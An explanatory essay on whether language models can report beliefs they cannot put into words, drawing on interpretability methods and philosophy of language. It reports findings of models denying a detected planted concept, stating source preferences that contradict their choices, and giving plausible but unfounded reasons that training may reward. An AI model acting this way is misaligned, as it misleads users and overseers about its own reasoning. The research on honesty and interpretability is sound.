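# Whether language models can report beliefs they cannot put into words

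## What a self-report is and how it can miss a belief

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. A self-report is a model's answer to a question about itself, such as what it believes, which of two views it favours, or why it answered as it did.

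A self-report consists of words, so a model cannot report a belief if the report would need words the model lacks. But "cannot put into words" covers several different situations, and in most of them there is no contradiction in saying that the model can report the belief.

Suppose an assistant has to pick one of two news stories for a reader. The stories tell the same events in much the same way, but one comes from the Courier and the other from the Herald. The assistant picks the Courier's story, and does the same with other stories on other days, so it seems to distrust the Herald. Real models behave like this. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models pairs of news stories with the same meaning, varied only the outlet's name, and asked which story showed higher journalistic standards. Several models consistently favoured certain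 outlets.

The model may have left its distrust unstated only because nobody asked. If it would state the distrust on request, the belief is verbalisable, even if the model never states it. The context may also prevent the model from answering. For example, the operator of the news site may have told the assistant never to criticise publishers, and without that instruction the model would answer freely.

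Vocabulary matters only in the two remaining cases. In the first, the Herald's stories might share a way of arranging quotations that some editors have a name for and the model does not. Someone could put that belief into words, but this model cannot. In the second, the model might respond to a pattern across thousands of numerical features that no sentence in any language captures. Teaching the model a new word would help only in the first case. The original contradiction holds in full only in the second, and people disagree about whether beliefs like that exist. Even then, a model might report that something about the Herald puts it off without being able to say what, as a person can say that a face looks wrong without being able to explain why.

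### From text to activations and back

If a model may hold a belief that it does not state, the obvious place to look for it is the computation that produces the model's text. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Goldstein and Levinstein, describes this computation step by step. The program cuts the input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. At the start, the list for "sat" in "The cat sat on the" carries information about that word alone. The lists then pass through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from earlier words to each list, and a small neural network then reworks the list. The list for "sat" can come to reflect that a cat did the sitting. The model uses the last token's list from the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next token, high for "mat" and low for "banana".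 The program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and starts again.

An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer and one word position. Each run produces new activations using the same weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Training first makes the model better at predicting existing text and then, in fine-tuning, makes it give answers that people or other models rate highly. An activation in a real model has thousands of entries, but each output step produces only one token, so much of what the activations carry can be missing from the output text.

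One of the two common ways researchers read activations is with a probe, a small separate program trained to guess some fact from the activations alone. Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is a model that Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. Probes could still predict from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

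The logit lens, which a pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, introduced in 2020, needs no training. It takes an activation from a middle layer and applies the step that normally comes only at the end, the conversion into scores for words. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) gives the formula as

z = W h,

where h is the activation at the chosen layer, W is the model's own output matrix, and z holds one score for each token in the vocabulary. The result approximates what the model would say if it had to stop computing there. *PatchLens* (2026) adds a warning: later layers may overwrite a word that ranks first at layer 10, and information on which the model relies may never appear as a top-ranked word at all. Still, the lens can catch a model out, as when Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found signs in the middle layers that a model had detected a planted concept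 whose presence it denied.

The lens produces only tokens from the model's vocabulary, so it is good for finding what a model could say but doesn't. A probe can in principle find something the model has no word for, if the researcher can sort examples of it into groups. Neither tool alone shows that the model uses what the tool finds.

Concept injection changes a model's activations instead of reading them. Researchers record the activations on text with some feature, such as being written all in capitals, and subtract the activations on comparable text without it. They add the difference to the model's activations while it runs and ask whether it notices anything. Because they know what they added, they can check the answer. However, Lindsey (2026) cautions in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that models encounter nothing like this in training or ordinary use.

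### What counts as a belief

An activation can contain information without being a belief. A reader can learn about the world from a dictionary and about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, but neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything, as Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Are Language Models Rational?*. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) separates two common notions of belief, one as holding something true and the other as an internal map that guides behaviour. A workable definition combines them, so that a belief is a state that represents something as true and guides what the model says and does.

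In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) turn this idea into four conditions for counting a representation inside a model as a belief. A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires that most of the sentences a representation marks as true are in fact true, on subjects where the model ought to know the answer. A representation can easily meet this requirement by accident. Levinstein and Herrmann (2025), in *Still no lie detector for language models*, re-examined probes that scored above 80% on common facts. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy dropped to between 40% and 60%. The probes had found something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but not in the negated ones.

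Coherence requires the representation to be consistent with logic and meaning. A model that counts "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true should also count "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true. Uniformity requires the same representation to work across subjects, such as cities and the sizes of numbers. Use requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces text. Researchers can test this by altering the activation. If they shift the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and the model starts recommending a newspaper for a walk in the rain, it was relying on that representation.

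These conditions are hard to apply to the Herald example. Whether an outlet is reliable is often contested, and Herrmann and Levinstein exclude contested claims from the tests for accuracy because nobody can grade the answers. A researcher would have to find the representation of truth using settled facts, then assume that it also applies to claims about newspapers. That assumption depends on uniformity, for which the evidence is thin. Herrmann and Levinstein cite work in which the direction that encodes truth differed even between affirmative and negated sentences about cities. It is therefore harder to attribute opinions to a model from internal evidence than to attribute knowledge of capitals.

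Some philosophers think that belief does not depend on internal mechanisms. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism about Belief*, holds that what someone believes depends on how they are disposed to act, think and feel. On the strictest version of this view, only behaviour counts, so even a solid balsa wood figure would have beliefs if it always behaved like a believer. Schwitzgebel thinks that conscious experience matters too, so for machines he proposes a substitute, "belief*", which requires only the right behaviour. A model believes* something if it affirms it when asked and when it is relevant to another question, rarely contradicts it, draws the obvious consequences, and continues to do all this until it gets new evidence. In March 2025 he judged that models generally fell short, although they came close enough on common knowledge such as the capital of France.

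Later evidence from *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) is more favorable to the models. Smolin and Wilder used 500 cases in each of three fields, including the screening of patients for kidney disease, and gave a range of models sixteen prompts about each case. Some prompts asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. From part of a model's answers, the researchers inferred a single number, its degree of belief, and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ordered the answers correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons; for weaker models, they did much worse. The probabilities that capable models stated outright were also fairly good measures of the degree of belief behind their decisions, so asking these models for a probability works on questions of this kind.

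Smolin and Wilder varied the question. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) instead varied the conversation, putting pressure on models without offering any relevant evidence. For instance, they got a model to agree that it and the user were friends who must trust each other, then insisted that Barcelona is the capital of Spain. Across the models and facts they tested, they found conversations in which a model gave up the fact or suspended judgement on it, though some newer models held out longer. They do not conclude that models have no beliefs, and their result doesn't contradict Smolin and Wilder's, since a state can organise sixteen answers about a patient and still give way when a user keeps pressing.

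If belief is nothing more than behaviour, there is no separate inner belief for a self-report to match, but the report can still be wrong about the behaviour. For example, a model's report that it treats all outlets alike is wrong if the model picks the Courier every time.

Others deny that models have beliefs of the relevant sort. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that because developers train models to predict tokens, any implicit beliefs the models have concern the statistics of tokens, not what words mean. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and humans track the truth because it helps them reproduce. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) makes a modest case for ascribing mental states to models, noting that people ascribe beliefs to animals without supposing that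 animal beliefs work exactly as human ones do.

This reply does not answer an objection from Hofweber and colleagues. They grant that a model may represent the world, even correctly. But they argue that a belief is defective if it is false, whereas a state in a purely pre-trained model is defective only if it predicts the training text badly, and a simple, false picture of the world might predict that text very well. They add that fine-tuning can change this by rewarding truthfulness. The assistants that people question have been fine-tuned, so the objection applies less strongly to them than to purely pre-trained models. How much less depends on how far their fine-tuning rewarded truth rather than pleasing answers.

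In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova takes from Shanahan the view that a chat assistant is a character the model plays. On this view, the character may have beliefs, as the narrator of a fictional diary does, even if the model has none. The working definition does not require consciousness, and a sceptic can read "belief" as "belief-like state" and still ask whether reports about that state are accurate.

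### Four faults behind one answer

If the reader asks the assistant why it distrusts the Herald, the assistant might reply that the Herald's fact-checking is weaker. That reply is plausible, but it could be wrong in four ways.

There may be no distrust to report. Perhaps the assistant tends to choose whichever story comes first in the list, and the Courier's happened to come first. Order effects are common enough that Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, showed their models every pair of sources in both orders. The reader's question presupposed an attitude, and the model supplied a reason for it. Lindsey notes that training text contains many descriptions people give of their own minds, from which a model can learn to produce such an account without having the attitude it describes.

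The distrust may also exist and steer the choice without the model having access to it when it answers. Lindsey's causal test for such access is whether the description would have changed if the state had been different. Khan and colleagues found a mismatch that points this way. When asked directly, GPT-4.1-Mini seemed to favour sources with fewer followers on the platform X, but when it chose between stories, it gave more weight to higher follower counts. Schuster and colleagues compared stated with actual trust in 195 combinations of model and source type. The stated preference ran in the same direction as the behaviour in 139 and in the opposite direction in 38. The models also agreed with one another more in what they stated than in what they did (0.77 against 0.59, where 1 is full agreement). One explanation is that models answer a direct question with the general opinion about credible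 sources, which they all picked up from similar text, and not with a description of their own habits. The difference could also arise because the direct question left out the conflicting facts that the models had to settle in the other test.

In the third fault, the model has access to its reason but lacks a word for it. It disfavors the Herald because of how the quotations are arranged, and the nearest phrase it has for this is "weaker fact-checking". That answer is more crude than false. A new word would fix this fault, but it wouldn't help a model that has no access to its reason.

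Finally, the model may have the belief, the access and the words, and withhold or distort the answer. An operator's instruction can make it refuse to answer, and training can lead it to distort the answer. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that answers questions about the weather. Its developers have measurements of rainfall but not of sunshine, so they can check only its answers about rainfall. An honest system, which always gives its own best estimate, would behave the same on every question they can check as a system that always gives the answer its evaluators would judge true. Both would earn the same reward, so the reward cannot favour the honest one. The paper proves that no training method that relies only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if the feedback is never mistaken.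 The proof does not show that dishonest systems are the usual result. But a model's reason for passing over the Herald is as hard for raters to check as an answer about sunshine. They can only reward a reason for sounding right, so they may reward the model for citing weak fact-checking even if that had nothing to do with the choice.

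## The case that whatever can be thought can be said

If the assistant has no word for the way the Herald arranges quotations, someone could supply one. According to a long-standing view in the philosophy of language, speakers can always extend their language to express a thought it can't yet express. If that is right, any belief a model holds could be expressed in some possible language.

### Searle, Katz and Harnad

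The American philosopher John Searle stated the view in *Speech Acts* (1969) as the principle of expressibility. Fraissler (2021), in *Thought, Language, and Reasoning*, writes it in symbols as

∀S ∀X (S means X → ◇∃E (E is an exact expression of X)).

Searle held that whenever a speaker means something, there could be an expression that says it exactly. The expression need not exist yet. As Navarro-Reyes (2009) explains in *Can We Say What We Mean?*, a speaker without the right words could learn them, or people could add them to the language. Searle allowed that a particular language may have limits, but he thought that no such limit was necessary.

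Searle also restricted the principle in two ways. A sentence can express a thought exactly and still fail to move or convince anyone, so the principle does not cover poetic and emotional effects. It also does not guarantee that other people can understand the exact expression, because Searle did not want to rule out, without argument, a language that only its speaker could understand. Fraissler thinks Wittgenstein showed that such a language is impossible, and so defends the stronger principle that whatever people can think, they can express in a way that others could in principle understand. The difference matters for self-reports because they are meant to inform other people.

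Searle supported the principle with examples of ordinary abbreviation. Someone who answers "Yes" to "Are you going to the movies?" could have said "Yes, I am going to the movies". Enos (2022), in *Philosophy and Translatability*, objects that such examples show only that speakers can fill in what they left out, not that every language has the resources to discuss the mass of neutrinos. Enos also doubts that speakers can always fill in everything, or that any finite request for a veggie burger could exclude every unwanted way of meeting it, such as a burger encased in concrete. *You can say what you think* defends the principle against such worries by denying that thoughts are propositions, which are contents that are true or false. A sentence might then express a thought even if no sentence fully encodes a proposition.

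In the 1970s, the philosopher Jerrold Katz proposed a principle of effability, which holds that every natural language has a sentence to express every proposition. It follows that a translator can in principle express the content of any sentence in any other language. Katz did not claim that the sentence would be short or graceful, and his thesis does not cover feelings or experiences that have no true-or-false content. The thesis is about languages, and Katz accepted that a real speaker might find some thoughts too long or complex to put into a sentence. A language model is a speaker in this sense, so even if English has a sentence for every proposition, a model that writes English could be unable to express one of its beliefs.

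Katz offered little direct evidence. He observed that speakers nearly always find a sentence for what they think, and that when they can't, people blame the speaker rather than the language. The linguist Edward Keenan replied that thoughts often come out imperfectly and that Katz had given no reason to blame the speaker rather than the language. He thought that languages express thoughts only precisely enough for efficient communication. For example, "John told Bill that he was sick" leaves open who was sick, and listeners work it out from context. Languages differ in what they leave open, so a translation can lose something.

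The two also disagreed about new words. Katz imagined an islander who studies physics in America and goes home to explain it in a language that has no words for it. The islander borrows or invents the words and combines them using the language's existing grammar. Katz held that the result is still the same language, just as English remained English when science added thousands of words to it. Keenan agreed, but said that the language could now express more than before, so Katz's thesis had been false of it before the words were added. Katz was asking what speakers could make a language express, while Keenan was asking what it can express as it stands. Keenan's question matters more for self-reports, because a model has to answer the reader's question about the Herald with the vocabulary it has.

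Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist who defends Katz's thesis, suggests in *Words, Propositions, Reference and Meaning* that speakers who lack a word can coin one and define it using words they already have. If the definition covers too much or too little, they can extend it, getting as close as they like to what they mean. He makes the same claim about translation in *The Origin of Words*. In *Computability and Effability* (2024), he limits the thesis to literal statements and says it does not require word-for-word translation. English can express "Schadenfreude" with a phrase, for example.

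Searle had exact expression in mind, but an approximation as close as one likes would be enough for most self-reports. If the assistant said that the Herald's stories tend to quote critics late and briefly, the reader could ask for more detail until she could recognise the habit herself.

Harnad says that a single counterexample would refute the thesis and that nobody has produced one. Navarro-Reyes explains why nobody could produce one against Searle's version. Anyone who offers an inexpressible thought as a counterexample has to indicate which thought it is, and doing so seems to express it. This protects the principle from refutation but is a poor reason to believe it, because nobody could state an inexpressible thought even if there were many. Katz's version is easier to test, since linguists can look for a sentence's equivalent in another language. Enos concludes that the cases they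 have found seriously undermine Katz's exact formulation, though a slightly weaker one may be true.

### Naming a single thought

Pruss (2025), in *The unthinkable and the ineffable*, gives an argument that, unlike Harnad's recipe, doesn't depend on finding a good definition. Suppose that Alice is thinking about one fact, F, and nothing else. The description "the fact that Alice is thinking about now" then picks out F. Someone can therefore stipulate that "Xyzzies" is a sentence whose content is F, which gives the language a sentence that expresses F. The argument requires only that the language can identify Alice and the time.

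The description that mentions Alice only fixes which fact the new sentence expresses, much as parents might point to a cot to show which baby they have named Rose. "Xyzzies" does not mean "Alice is thinking about something", so the sentence would still express F after Alice had started thinking about something else.

Pruss points out that the argument fails if Alice cannot think about F alone. A thinker might be able to think F only together with two other facts, G and H, and people might have no way to tell F apart from them. His example is God, who makes no errors and thinks every fact. God could not think F without also thinking its infinitely many logical consequences, and people might be unable to distinguish F from some of them. Pruss doubts that this problem arises for human thoughts, because a description such as "the primary fact Alice was thinking about" would pick out the right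 fact. He concludes that if humans cannot express something in any extension of their language, they cannot think it either.

The time is easier to identify in a language model than in Alice's case, because a researcher can specify the exact layer and word position at which the model computed an activation. A single fact is harder to identify, since an activation can carry many pieces of information at once and nothing in its numbers marks one of them as primary. A researcher would first have to separate the belief from everything computed along with it, perhaps with a probe. If the model only ever computes the belief in a mixture that nobody can separate, the stipulation fails for the reason Pruss gives.

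The argument also applies no matter who names the belief. A researcher could stipulate that "Xyzzies" expresses a belief found in the model's activations, and the belief would then be expressible even if the model had never encountered the word. But it would not be verbalisable until something connected the word to the state, so that the model could use the word in a self-report. This is why some researchers train new words into models.

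### Concepts learned from text

Another argument applies only to language models. A model starts training without any concepts. If it trains only on text, it learns a distinction because the distinction helps it predict what people wrote. The concepts it learns should therefore be ones the writers had words for, and those words are in its vocabulary. A child may recognise a smell for years before learning what to call it, but a model has no experience of smells apart from what people have written about them. On this argument, models should be better able than people to say what they think.

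*Understanding AI* (2024) supports the idea that models get concepts from text. It argues that large bodies of text mirror the world in some way and that models already understand the language they generate, at least in an elementary sense. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes Bender and Koller's opposing view that a system cannot learn meaning from linguistic form alone. Despite his confidence in language, Harnad holds in *Language Writ Large* (2024) that ChatGPT lacks direct sensorimotor grounding, the connection through sensing and acting between words and the things they refer to. If the sceptics are right, a model has plenty of words but no concepts for them to express.

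Even if models get their concepts from text, they may not have a word for each one. Training favours any distinction that helps predict the next token, whether or not an author named it. The Othello model's activations, for example, distinguished black, white and empty squares, though it had no words for them. Similarly, a language model could learn from many examples how the Herald's stories arrange quotations, and so predict those stories better, even if nobody had ever described the habit.

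Many current models also learn from sources other than existing text. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. A model scored on whether its code runs may benefit from a distinction no programmer has described between kinds of code. Models trained on images encounter differences in shape and shade that the captions leave out.

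None of this shows that models have beliefs nobody could put into words. People have words for the squares on an Othello board, and Harnad's recipe could supply words for much else. But it does mean that learning from text doesn't guarantee that a model has the words for what it believes. The argument works best for subjects that people discuss at length. A model probably has words for most of the usual reasons to distrust a newspaper, such as bias or careless fact-checking, but is less likely to have a word for a quirk of layout that nobody thought worth mentioning.

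### Naming a belief and informing a listener

Suppose Alice tells Bob "Xyzzies". Her sentence expresses F, but Bob learns only that she believes whatever she was thinking about when someone introduced the word. She has named her belief without telling him its content. This satisfies Searle's principle, which does not require anyone else to understand the expression, but not Fraissler's.

A definition would inform Bob, but only if he already understood the words in it, and he can't have learned all his words from definitions. *Symbol grounding and the origin of language* describes dictionaries as having a core of fairly concrete words that people learn early, through direct experience. Once people know these, they can learn the rest from definitions alone.

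Pruss distinguishes two ways of extending a language. A weak extension defines new words using only existing ones, as when mathematicians define "continuous" in terms of "limit". A strong extension needs something outside language, such as pointing to an example, and Pruss thinks people can express some of their thoughts only through a strong extension.

A model could do something like pointing by giving examples. Suppose the assistant calls the Herald's way of arranging quotations "brindled". It can't define the word, but it marks a hundred stories as brindled and a hundred as not. If the reader studies them and can then sort new stories as the assistant does, she has probably learned the word. She might instead have learned to recognize something that often accompanies the arrangement. If brindled stories tend to be long, for example, she should also try sorting short brindled stories and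 long ones that aren't brindled. Once she knows what "brindled" means, she can judge whether it is a good reason to prefer the Courier.

She may never learn the pattern, perhaps because it depends on thousands of small features or on a concept that humans cannot form. The word would still help her predict the assistant's choices, because she could count how often it calls a story brindled and check whether it then chooses the Courier's version. But she would not know why it rejected the Herald's.

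Defenders of expressibility can respond to such a case in two ways. If they follow Searle, they can say that "brindled" expresses the belief whether or not anyone else understands it, but they then concede that a belief can be expressible even if nobody who hears it expressed can understand it. If they follow Fraissler, they must hold that somebody else could in principle learn the word. They would be wrong if no other listener could ever learn it, but one reader's failure would not prove this, since a more patient reader or another model might succeed. Searle's version is easier to defend, but it offers little to a reader who wants to know what the assistant believes.

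## The case that some beliefs have no words

Opponents of Searle's principle cannot give an example of an unstatable thought, but they can still argue that such thoughts exist. In the same way, someone can show that a town has more residents than telephones without naming anyone who lacks a telephone.

### More propositions than sentences

A possible world is a way things could be, complete enough to settle whether any given statement is true. Many philosophers identify a proposition with the set of possible worlds in which it is true. Three worlds give eight such sets, and n worlds give 2^n. If there are infinitely many worlds, the sets are uncountable, which means that even an endless list would leave some out. But sentences are countable. A language has a finite vocabulary and every sentence has a finite length, so a list of the one-word sentences, then the two-word sentences, and so on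 would eventually reach any given sentence. Most propositions therefore have no sentence of their own.

No list of propositions is complete. Given any list and an endless series of different worlds, we can define a new proposition that is true in the first world exactly when the first proposition on the list is false there, true in the second world exactly when the second proposition is false there, and so on. The new proposition differs from every proposition on the list in at least one world, so it is not on the list.

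Hofweber's *Inexpressible Properties and Propositions* (2006) discusses a version of the argument that uses real numbers. There are uncountably many real numbers, and for each one there is the property of being larger than that number. A language has only countably many phrases, so it can't have a separate phrase for each of these properties.

He replies that one sentence can express different propositions in different contexts. The philosophers David Kaplan and David Lewis had already analysed this dependence on context. Ancient Greek had no phrase that always meant "tastes better than Diet Pepsi", but a speaker with a glass of Diet Pepsi in front of him could have said "tastes better than this".

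Hofweber therefore distinguishes three senses in which a language can express a property. In the strictest sense, the language has a phrase that expresses the property in every context. In a weaker sense, it has a phrase that expresses the property in some context that speakers are actually in. In the loosest sense, it has a phrase that would express the property in some context, even if no speaker is ever in it. Ancient Greek could express the Diet Pepsi property only in the loosest sense, because the drink did not exist when people spoke the language.

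The loosest sense answers the counting argument. "Larger than this" is a single phrase, but it expresses a different property for each number that the context supplies, so countably many phrases can cover uncountably many properties. In a simplified form of Hofweber's notation, "some property is F" is equivalent to

∃y₁ ∃y₂ … (F(P₁) ∨ F(P₂) ∨ …),

where P₁, P₂ and so on are all the predicates that the language can form, and each y stands for a word such as "this" inside one of them. Each y can take any object as its value, including any real number.

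This account of inexpressible properties relies on the strong assumption that contexts can supply objects no speaker could point to or describe, such as a number whose decimal places follow no rule. Schindler (2021) poses a problem for the account in *Deflationary Theories of Properties and Their Ontology*, and Hofweber (2017) himself doubts, in *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, that context helps much with real numbers.

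To be self-reported, a belief must be expressible in more than the loosest sense. The assistant has to express it in the current conversation, and the reader has to know what "this" refers to. If one of the Herald's stories is on the screen, the assistant can say "I distrust stories that arrange quotations like this". It could not use "this" to refer to a pattern in its activations that neither it nor the reader could pick out.

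Even if the counting argument succeeds, it may not show that anyone has a belief without words. Hofweber notes in the later essay that similar reasoning suggests a mind like ours can have only countably many types of thought. The propositions that no sentence expresses may then be ones that nobody can think either. They would limit what people and models can believe, rather than which of their beliefs they can report.

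### A finite count

A language model runs on a computer that stores each number in a fixed number of bits, so it has finitely many possible states and finitely many possible reports of a given length. The counting argument can be restated for this case. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and an activation consists of 5,000 numbers of 8 bits each. There are then (10^5)^100 = 10^500 possible reports of 100 tokens, but 2^40,000, or about 10^12,041, possible states of the activation. If every state were a different belief, almost none of the beliefs could have its own 100-token report.

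Longer reports close the gap. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, give a formula for the largest number of tokens that a list of numbers could store:

L ≤ (d × b) / log₂|V|,

where d is the length of the list, b is the number of bits per number and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The same calculation shows how many tokens it takes to give every state its own report. Here it is 40,000 / 16.61, or about 2,408.2, so 2,409 tokens would be enough. That is a few pages of text.

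This figure is a minimum because it counts every string of tokens as a usable report, including gibberish. Reports in ordinary language need more tokens. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) studies what an AI agent must store to keep track of a situation. In principle, a state of 110 to 281 bits would fit into 7 to 17 tokens, but plain language took about 20 tokens for each component of the state. A more compact code took about 10.5 tokens per component, but the model reading it did so less reliably.

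A fact can take too long to state and still be expressible in words. Hofweber gives the example of the exact distance between every two grains of sand on Earth. There are about 10^24 grains, so nobody could live long enough to list all the distances, but a person could state any one of them. He distinguishes such cases from facts that people could not express even with unlimited time and memory. An activation is much easier to state, since someone could read out its 5,000 numbers, but a listener would then know which state the model was in without knowing what it believed.

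The count also includes a vast number of states that the model never enters. Its weights and the text so far determine each activation, apart from small differences from hardware rounding. After 100 tokens of text, the model could have computed at most 10^500 different activations, which is also the number of possible 100-token reports. Quoting the text would therefore identify the activation to anyone with a copy of the model, but like Alice's "Xyzzies", it would not explain what the activation represents.

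Measurements also suggest that models use much less than the raw capacity of their numbers. Kuratov and colleagues left the small model Llama-3.2-1B unchanged and adjusted a single list of 2,048 input numbers until the model could reproduce a chosen text from it. With passages from books, the list supplied about 2,120 bits of information, although its numbers could in theory store 32,768. The researchers built these lists specifically to reproduce text, so the result does not directly measure ordinary activations. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the information in ordinary activations, using the same model and texts of up to 1,024 tokens. In each layer, the information increased as the text got longer and then levelled off.

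Most importantly, distinct states need not be distinct beliefs. Changing the last bit of one number in an activation produces a new state, but it usually doesn't affect what the model says or does. A belief has to guide both, so a difference that affects neither is not a difference in belief. Many thousands of activations could amount to the same distrust of the Herald.

The count does show how much a short report can leave out. According to *Beyond tokens* (2026), a single token carries at most about 15 to 17 bits of information about the activation that produced it. Choosing one token discards the alternatives, their probabilities and the model's uncertainty. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) compares about 15 bits for a token with 40,960 bits for an activation of 2,560 numbers, a ratio of about 1 to 2,700. If the reader asks for a one-word verdict on the Herald and gets "unreliable",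 she does not learn how sure the assistant was or whether "biased" came a close second. But she can ask about both, and the bit counts do not identify any belief that a longer answer would have to omit.

### Concepts that people lack

A missing concept could be a more serious obstacle than a lack of space. A honeybee can represent where nectar is, but not that Greece is in an economic crisis. Hofweber suggests that other creatures might be as far beyond people as people are beyond the bee. Such creatures could give examples of facts that no human could put into words.

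Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, consider whether AI systems could be such creatures. They call what a system represents "alien content" when humans have no equivalent. In one example, people in a community are dying younger and nobody knows why. Researchers give an AI system a wide range of data, including medical records, weather data, crime reports and traffic records. The system finds a crucial factor and identifies where it occurs: in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor might be a disease that nobody has named yet. It might also be something that spans categories such as disease and violence, so people would struggle to say even what kind of thing it is.

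Hofweber proposes a test for whether a truth is beyond people in principle. It is beyond them if a creature that grasped the truth and had mastered human language could not explain it to them, however hard it tried. Language models have mastered human language well enough to make this more than a thought experiment. The factor behind the early deaths would probably not be beyond people, because the system could keep pointing out cases until they learned to recognise new ones. People could also define the factor as whatever causes these deaths. On Hofweber's account, English may have acquired the word "quark" in a similar way, either through a theory that describes quarks or through their effects on instruments.

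Pointing out cases helps only if people know what they are supposed to learn. In the first example, they at least know that the system is sorting things by whether they have the factor. Cappelen and Dever's other main example is a system that draws maps and may redesign its own methods. Over time it might mix spatial, temporal and political relations in one layout and use symbols that mean something only in combination. Eventually people might not recognise the result as a map. Cappelen and Dever also suggest that a language model's outputs could have contents that are neither true nor false, such as complex constraints on probabilities.

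However, the further a content is from anything that could be true or false, the harder it is to call the state that carries it a belief. If a belief represents something as true, a state that only constrains probabilities may not qualify. Cappelen and Dever face the same difficulty in answering the philosopher Donald Davidson, who denied that any two languages could be impossible to translate into one another. Their first reply is that people might recognise a system's sorting as intelligent and still have no categories that match it. Their second is that translation in Davidson's style depends on the speaker having beliefs and desires, whereas AI systems may have states "only analogically like beliefs". The second reply defends the possibility of alien content against Davidson, but makes it doubtful that the content belongs to a belief. The first doesn't raise that doubt, and it fits better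 with the rest of the book, which argues that ChatGPT does have beliefs.

There is little direct evidence that models have alien content. Cappelen and Dever cite a 2023 study in which Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe what activates individual neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model. Only a small fraction of the descriptions captured much of what a neuron did. One neuron responded to expressions of certainty, such as "beyond a shadow of a doubt". GPT-4 tentatively linked another to truth, skin or sun. A neuron with such an odd description might respond to a concept that humans don't have, or to several ordinary concepts at once. Cappelen and Dever accept that the findings do not straightforwardly show alien content.

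Asking the model would not settle the matter. Trott points out in *Language models and the ineffable* that a test that uses only text must describe in words what it tests for, so it cannot test for something that no words describe. Trott also warns against treating what is hard to say as impossible to say. English speakers agree much less on names for smells than on names for what they see, but speakers of Jahai, a language of hunter-gatherers, name smells as consistently as they name what they see.

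If people came across alien content, they could look for the nearest human equivalent, which might capture part of it, as a description captures part of what a painting shows. They could also borrow the system's own term. Suppose a system's red light flashes whenever it detects some feature, and people call things with that feature "gloobish". If "gloobish" just means "has the feature that makes the red light flash", the word is easy to introduce but conveys very little. For the alien content to become part of human language, the light must fix the word's meaning without being part of it, as the mention of Alice did for "Xyzzies". Cappelen and Dever are unsure whether a stipulation can achieve this when the source is a machine, because people usually borrow meanings by deferring to speakers who know more, and they may not be able to defer to a machine.

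Familiar words can also express alien content. Cappelen and Dever argue that when a system outputs "Lucie is high risk", the sentence alone does not guarantee that the system means what an English speaker would mean by it. The assistant might likewise use "unreliable" for something other than unreliability. Its answer would be fluent, so the reader would have no reason to suspect that a word was missing. She could find out only by comparing the stories that the assistant calls unreliable with those that turn out to contain errors.

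### Concepts for a model's own states

*LLMs might have subjective experiences, but no concepts for them*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that models may lack concepts for their own states because they learn concepts from human text, which describes human states. Further training then makes a model better at tasks such as fixing software. Neither stage rewards the model for forming concepts of its own states or telling anyone about them, whereas humans evolved to signal things about themselves because it was useful. A model can therefore have a detailed concept of physical pain, which it probably never feels, but no concept for the states it does have. The post is about conscious experience, but the argument also applies to internal states that are not conscious.

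One commenter replied by imagining that trees have some faint experience and that someone connects a tree to the part of the human brain that produces language. The resulting words would not be a neutral account of the tree's experience, because they would also depend on how the language machinery interprets its inputs. The post's author partly agreed, and added that the machinery would need concepts corresponding to the processes behind the experience and would have to be causally entangled with them.

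A word for a state can therefore help a model report that state only if the state can affect the report. Suppose developers teach a model the word "glim" for the state it is in when two answers are almost equally likely. If the near-tie doesn't affect the computation that produces the self-report, the model will use "glim" whenever the word seems to fit the conversation, just as it can use "pain" appropriately without feeling any. If the near-tie does affect that computation, even a model without the word could describe the choice as unusually close.

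Existing words may already fit some states. One commenter on the post doubted that models could describe their states reliably, given how badly they explain how they solved a maths problem. Another agreed that models lack the kind of feedback from which people learn to describe themselves, but thought that a model could represent something like a feeling of confidence. Smolin and Wilder found that the probabilities capable models state fit the models' decisions fairly well, which gives the second view some support, at least for confidence about the questions they studied.

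The argument also proves less about beliefs than it may seem to. Someone with low blood sugar may become irritable without ever having heard of blood sugar. She has no concept of it, so she has no belief about it, even an unsayable one. Likewise, a model without a concept for one of its states does not believe that it is in that state. Its self-report will be incomplete because it omits a fact about the model, but the model has no belief about that fact to report.

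The case is different if the state is itself a belief about something else. The assistant might have no concept for its state of distrust towards the Herald, but what that state represents, that the Herald is unreliable, is easy to put into English. The assistant could then say "the Herald is unreliable" without being able to say anything about the state that made it say so. That may be enough for a reader who wants to know the assistant's opinion of the newspaper.

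### Skills that nobody can state

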